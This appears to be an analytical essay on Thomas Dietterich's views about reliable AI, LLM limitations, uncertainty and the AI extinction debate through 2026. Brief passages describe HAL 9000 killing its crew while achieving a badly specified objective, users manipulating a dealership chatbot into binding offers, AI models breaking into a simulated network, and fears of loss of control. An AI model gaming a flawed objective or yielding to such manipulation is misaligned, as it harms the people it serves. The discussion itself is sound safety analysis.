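| Watch constantly for anomalies and near misses | Monitor itself, the people and the surroundings | B | C |
| Look for several explanations | Use varied models that can disagree | D | D |
| Keep track of the whole situation | Build a picture that people can share | A | C |
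| Practise improvising | Replan with people as events unfold | F | D |
| Let whoever knows most decide | Model each member's expertise, including its own | No grade | No grade |

Adding people raises the grade for improvising but lowers the grade for following the situation. Dietterich blamed the lower grade on poor interfaces and poor communication. Near misses are also difficult to recognise. In an example from his 2024 talk, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a self-driving car. The car measures the two metres of clearance that its rules require and records no problem. To recognise the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

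Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot handle its mistakes. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Officers might manage that error rate if they have time to check each match, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not, so Dietterich objects to putting face recognition in body cameras.

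He also wants AI to watch the team for overconfidence and complacency, and to be able to halt operations. This fits the rule in such organizations that anyone may stop the work. But these alarms will sometimes be false too, and stopping is not always safe, as his own example of the icy road shows. When Neumann asked who should be in charge, Dietterich said that every member shares responsibility for the team's performance, but moral responsibility stays with the human leader.

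*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the five practices to a language-model agent that splits a task into small steps and takes a vote among several model outputs at each step. The paper describes the vote as deference to expertise. That is a loose reading, because in Dietterich's version the nurse who spots the problem overrules everyone else, but the others would outvote her in this system.

### HAL and the wrong objective

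Dietterich's favourite film about AI is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. He told Neumann that the deaths are a side effect of HAL creatively achieving the objective its creators gave it, and that HAL doesn't "go rogue". He described this to Kumar as the main risk in any software: "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing".

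People who worry about misaligned AI make the same point. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents a research agenda for systems smarter than people. The problems it lists include the difficulty of specifying goals about the real world and "edge cases that still satisfy the goal". HAL's solution is one such edge case.

Dietterich, who in 2015 had thought runaway superintelligence unlikely, treats a wrong objective as a familiar engineering problem, to be solved by finding out what people want, writing it down correctly, and checking that the system does it. But people who fear misalignment expect the problem to get worse as systems grow more capable, because such systems can find more ways to satisfy a badly written goal.

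HAL is also an awkward example for Dietterich's technical programme. An anomaly detector would have found nothing unusual, since HAL knew the ship and the crew well, and a competence model might have correctly predicted that the mission would succeed. Both tools help when a system faces situations it can't handle. His remaining defences against a capable system with the wrong goal are careful specification and a human team able to stop the machine.

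### What counts as understanding

In November 2019 Dietterich went on The TWIML AI Podcast to discuss whether machines understand anything. Machine learning researchers had been arguing about this on Twitter, and he had just written a blog post about it. Clark (2019) quotes the post in *Import AI 171*. Dietterich wanted researchers to stop arguing over "genuine" understanding and decide which capabilities systems should have in 5, 10 or 50 years. He asked them to suppress hype and to measure objectively where systems "do and do not understand their users, their goals, and the broader world". He also asked critics to stop calling successes "fake".

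On this view, understanding can be partial. According to the podcast's notes, he counted even very narrow examples as understanding, so a program can understand one kind of request and nothing else. It is then useful to ask where the program's understanding stops, which is also what a competence model is meant to estimate.

*What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) takes the opposing view, concluding that fluency with language is not comprehension. IBM promoted Watson, its quiz-show champion, as understanding natural language "with all its ambiguity and complexity", but Watson then failed in medicine. Dietterich could reply that Watson understood quiz clues but not medicine, and that IBM should have measured the difference before selling it to hospitals. But his position depends on good tests, and according to the article, these have proved hard to devise.

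The dispute has continued since Watson. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that large language models appear to have some understanding of language, and that people now use such claims to argue about whether AI is safe.

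## 2023 to 2026: language models and extinction warnings after ChatGPT

The argument of 2015 returned a few months after ChatGPT's release, with more signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's best-known researchers signed it. Dietterich gave his reaction in AIhub's *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse* (2023), a conversation among six researchers.

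### Two letters and a fake kidnapping

Dietterich agreed with the linguist Emily Bender and other critics that concern about extinction was "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate threats. He worried most about deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) and social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person instead of breaking into a computer. He thought programmers could keep hardening their software, but he offered no comparable defence for the human mind. Criminals told a woman he knew that they were holding her daughter, and let her talk to a synthetic version of her daughter. It took about an hour to work out that the call was fake.

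Dietterich said he was "just stunned" that such dangers had not occurred to him until they happened. He was being hard on himself, since in 2014 he had told GiveWell about malware that imitates bank customers and bots that spread false stories. The new danger was that a machine could imitate a particular person well enough to fool her own mother.

Dietterich gave two arguments about extinction itself. He could not say whether AI, climate change or synthetic biology was the most likely threat, and he had learned from working with ecologists that every species dies out eventually, "so it's a matter of when, not if". Both are weak reasons to set the subject aside. Not knowing which threat is most likely is a reason to study all of them, and the ecologists' rule holds whether a species dies out in fifty years or a million. The claim that extinction warnings distract from other harms needs evidence.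 Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, who led the conversation, feared that the warnings skewed public debate, but she had also noticed BBC and Guardian articles responding with calls for action on near-term problems.

Dietterich said that the organisations behind the two statements got most of their money from donors worried about existential risk, and that the statements were "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He reported the critics' suspicion that companies such as OpenAI might gain from rules that kept competitors out, though he admitted that he didn't know the people involved. He thought Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, were genuinely concerned, and that the others involved might be exploiting them.

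A funder's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The Future of Life Institute had also funded some of Dietterich's research. He is chief scientist of BigML, which sells a machine learning platform. A post on the company's blog, atakancetinsoy's *What's Wrong with LLMs (Large Language Models)*, advertised the platform alongside his criticism of LLMs. Neither connection makes his work wrong. The way he sorts the signatories also weakens the argument, because if Hinton and Bengio are sincere, suspicion of the others is no reason to discount what those two believe.

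Sanmay Das, a computer scientist then at George Mason University, also thought that money was distorting the debate, and he did not rank AI with nuclear war or climate change. But he handled this suspicion better than Dietterich, who mentioned no second thoughts. Das questioned himself when people he greatly respected disagreed, and he admitted that he could not have foreseen how fast language technology would improve.

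### A model that never answers "unknown"

Four days after that conversation appeared, AIhub posted the video of Dietterich's Valencia lecture, *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead* (2023). The slides for a later version, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (Dietterich, 2024), give the argument in the most detail. He begins by praising LLMs as the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems, then lists their flaws and proposes a different design.

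| Flaw | His example or explanation | Part of his design meant to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| False and contradictory answers | GPT-4 gave false answers to 40 percent of questions designed to trip it up | Separate store of facts |
| Dangerous or offensive answers | Racist rants, instructions for crimes | Self-monitoring |
| High cost; facts that are hard to update | The network's weights hold the facts | Separate store of facts |
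| No sources | Users cannot easily trace an answer to documents | Separate store of facts |
| Poor non-linguistic knowledge | Mistakes about objects in space | None yet |
| Conversations that go "off the rails" | Sample dialogues | Model of the situation |
| Weak planning and reasoning | LLMs solved fewer planning puzzles than people did | Planning and reasoning modules |

Dietterich traces these problems to one cause. He argues that an LLM is a statistical model of a knowledge base, but people want the knowledge base itself. He imagines a small database of four executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. If someone looks up where Karen Lynch works, and she isn't in the database, it returns "unknown". A statistical model of the same database gives California with 75 percent probability and Oregon with 25 percent. The correct answer is Rhode Island. The insect classifier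 failed in much the same way.

LLMs can get rare answers wrong even when they have seen them. Dietterich cites *Embers of Autoregression*, the paper on next-word prediction from his TWIML reading list, for the finding that LLMs replace an unusual true answer with a more probable false one. He calls this "auto-correcting the world".

Dietterich thinks the industry's fixes mostly don't address the underlying cause. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Engineers can then update the documents without retraining the network, and the network can be ten times smaller. But he cites a 2023 evaluation of four AI search services in which the retrieved documents did not fully support 48.5 percent of the generated sentences. Training on human ratings reduces offensive answers but doesn't eliminate them, and it damages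 calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. He was more impressed by an experiment in which an outside program checked GPT-4's plans and reported the errors back to GPT-4, which greatly improved the results on 50 problems that GPT-4 had previously failed.

In his own design, one module handles only language. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked simple statements, such as "the E. W. Scripps Company owns the television station KTNV-TV". The language module queries the graph and adds new facts to it as it reads. A situation model tracks what each speaker wants, believes and has already said. To reply, the system updates the situation model, extends its plan for the conversation and looks up the facts it needs before writing a sentence. Other modules handle planning, formal reasoning and memory of past events, and a supervisor coordinates all the modules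 and checks that the output is acceptable.

The graph had a precedent in NELL, a program led by Tom Mitchell, who later interviewed Dietterich. From 2010 to 2018, NELL extracted facts from text and weighed the evidence for and against each one. Dietterich wanted someone to build another NELL that used LLMs to read the text.

In the slides, Dietterich promises "no hallucinations", which is too strong. The language module still has to turn documents into facts and questions into queries. If it misreads a page about who owns the television station, the graph will return the wrong owner every time and cite a source for it. Dietterich acknowledges other gaps. People disagree about what is true, and a graph of separate facts is poorly suited to general rules or continuous processes, such as water filling a container. The lecture's abstract, in Oregon State University's *What's wrong with LLMs and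 what we should be building instead*, expresses the belief that the design can address all the shortcomings of LLMs, but in the slides he marks non-linguistic knowledge as unaddressed.

He discussed the subject on three podcasts. According to its outline, The Gradient's hundredth episode, a two-hour conversation, has about 17 minutes on the lecture's themes and an earlier segment on LLMs learning the results of inference "without learning first principles". The January 2024 episode of The TWIML AI Podcast covered modular and monolithic designs and RAG as a kind of memory module, according to its notes. In October 2024, Eye on A.I. had eleven minutes on scientific discovery and symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits the data, then about five minutes on the limits of LLMs in scientific research.

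### Is machine learning in crisis?

In later interviews, Dietterich broadened his complaint. He told both Oberlin College's president and Mitchell that machine learning is in a crisis in Thomas Kuhn's sense. Kuhn held that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework until they accumulate failures that the framework can't explain, and some of them look for another. The framework Dietterich considers in crisis is statistical learning. He told Mitchell on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast that companies have tried it with more money, data and computing power than he could have imagined, and that it's "just not good enough".

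Dietterich's main criticism of LLMs is that they interpolate between the examples they have seen and do badly beyond them. In about 1998 he asked the statistician Leo Breiman when it was safe to extrapolate, and Breiman answered, "Don't." Scientists can extrapolate because they find invariants, relationships that hold well outside the cases anyone has measured. Engineers have used Newton's law of gravitation to guide spacecraft past planets that were unknown in his lifetime. Dietterich hopes that research on cause and effect will enable machines to find such relationships.

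He supports the charge with two examples of models failing to apply rules they can state. He told Oberlin's president that a model trained on eight-digit multiplication still can't multiply sixteen- or thirty-two-digit numbers. An LLM can also recite the rules of chess and judge whether a move is legal, but it starts making illegal moves when it plays.

Both examples concern a network working alone. A system that can write and run code can avoid these failures, because one line of code multiplies numbers of almost any length exactly, and a short program can reject illegal chess moves. Dietterich credits LLMs with writing code in his slides, and he told Mitchell that a very small program could handle the chess rules perfectly. He complained that the network doesn't learn that program. This matters for understanding how networks generalise, but it matters less to somebody who only needs the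 correct answer. Few people can multiply sixteen-digit numbers in their heads, even if they know the rule, so a network's failure to do so doesn't show that it hasn't learned the rule.

Dietterich wants to see a model turn a stated rule into correct play. Good chess scores wouldn't show that, since he grants that companies could train models to play legally. A newly invented game would be a fairer test because there would be no past matches to learn from.

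The mathematical results of 2026 pose a harder problem for Dietterich. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. No training data contained the proof, because nobody had proved the local smoothing conjecture before. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. In the 2023 AIhub conversation, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University had called ChatGPT "very bad at maths", then added that in AI "you can't predict anything".

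Dietterich could reply that the proof is still interpolation, because it recombines known techniques and so lies among the training examples in some large enough space. But human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and they had not found this proof in 35 years, so interpolation in this sense isn't much of a weakness. The result also counts against his statement to Oberlin's president that LLMs don't understand what an argument is, at least for mathematical arguments.

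He made the same remark about evidence, where his position is stronger. In his 2015 Edge essay, he had already distinguished mathematics from the sciences that need experiments. The October proof doesn't show that LLMs can find an invariant in noisy measurements of rivers or drugs, which is a different task from proving a theorem.

"Crisis" is still a doubtful word for a field whose methods solve harder problems each year. The failures Dietterich lists are real. He told Oberlin's president, for example, that lawyers had cited non-existent cases in more than 150 legal proceedings. But Kuhn also thought that scientists could live with unexplained failures for a long time while their framework kept producing results, and machine learning in 2026 seems closer to that situation than to a crisis.

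### Not knowing what it has not read

In the Mitchell interview, Dietterich also applied his older work on uncertainty to LLMs. He said they can more or less characterise their aleatoric uncertainty, because anyone can ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. He said they have trouble detecting whether their training data included anything relevant, because the data are too big to keep and consult.

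His division is less clear than it sounds. Suppose a model gives five different birth years for an obscure mayor. The mayor has only one birth year, and more data of the same sort would supply it, so the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty by Dietterich's own definition. A model that gives the same wrong year five times is more dangerous, because repeating the question doesn't reveal the error.

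*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper on Dietterich's TWIML reading list, found evidence that models have some of this self-knowledge. Large models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly, but they did so less reliably on new kinds of task, which is the situation that worries Dietterich. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about subjects that were rare in its training data.

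A system that can search for sources before answering depends less on being able to tell whether a source was in its training data, but it has to decide which sources to trust. Dietterich thinks LLMs are poorly prepared for this, because machine learning has usually assumed that people supply clean data and the algorithm treats all of it as true. That assumption fails for a model trained on Reddit and YouTube. He would like systems to check sources against one another and trace each answer to the data behind it. He was excited about the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, because researchers can search all of the models' training data and study how to do this.

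### Agents that act and agents that attack

Mistakes do more harm when a system can act on them. Dietterich told Mitchell that users had manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into offering two cars for the price of one and declaring the offer legally binding. The chatbot did not understand what its words would commit the dealer to. A travel agent program could strand its user in an airport for a day. A program that manages a calendar has to know about its owner's dates and medical appointments, and might share them with a colleague's program.

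He was partly drawing on his own failure. In the 2000s he had helped to start a company, Smart Desktop, whose software gathered the files, websites and emails for each of a user's projects. After four test releases, the founders concluded that keeping the program up to date took more effort than the program saved. He said they had built a tool that did one job well, but its users also needed tools for other jobs.

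OpenAI's October figures support Dietterich on reliability, since its agents still failed at more than half of even the shorter research tasks. But they don't support his doubts about whether agents are worth the effort, because the researchers' heavy daily use of AI is hard to explain if supervising the agents takes more work than it saves.

Dietterich's 2023 view that software is easier to defend than people is now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test favoured the attackers because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network,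 and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Defenders can also use such models to find weaknesses first. Even so, at that price the "ongoing struggle" to harden software looks at least as urgent as stopping the fake phone calls.

### A signature in November 2026

The extinction debate that Dietterich had called a distraction reached a much larger public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected a gradual and manageable transition but now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very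 soon. A fundraising motive is a poor explanation for his change of mind.

Dietterich had meanwhile joined two more public discussions, AIhub's *Agentic AI* (2025) and a video panel on perceptions of AI that AIhub (2026) posted in January. In November his name appeared under *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, before Anthropic's stock market listing.

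The Center had also published the 2023 sentence on extinction, so Dietterich was now signing a statement from one of the organisations whose letters he had compared to political fundraising. He may have changed his mind about the Center or just agreed with the text. In 2014 he had seen no evidence that an intelligence explosion was likely. The statement treats the attempt to build self-improving AI as real and reckless, but he could endorse it and still doubt that the attempt will succeed.

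His signature doesn't show that he now fears extinction, since Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include AI safety researchers, critics concerned with ethics, and accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible. He doesn't discuss human extinction in either the Oberlin or the Mitchell interview, so the July 2023 conversation is still the best guide to his views on it among his published conversations.
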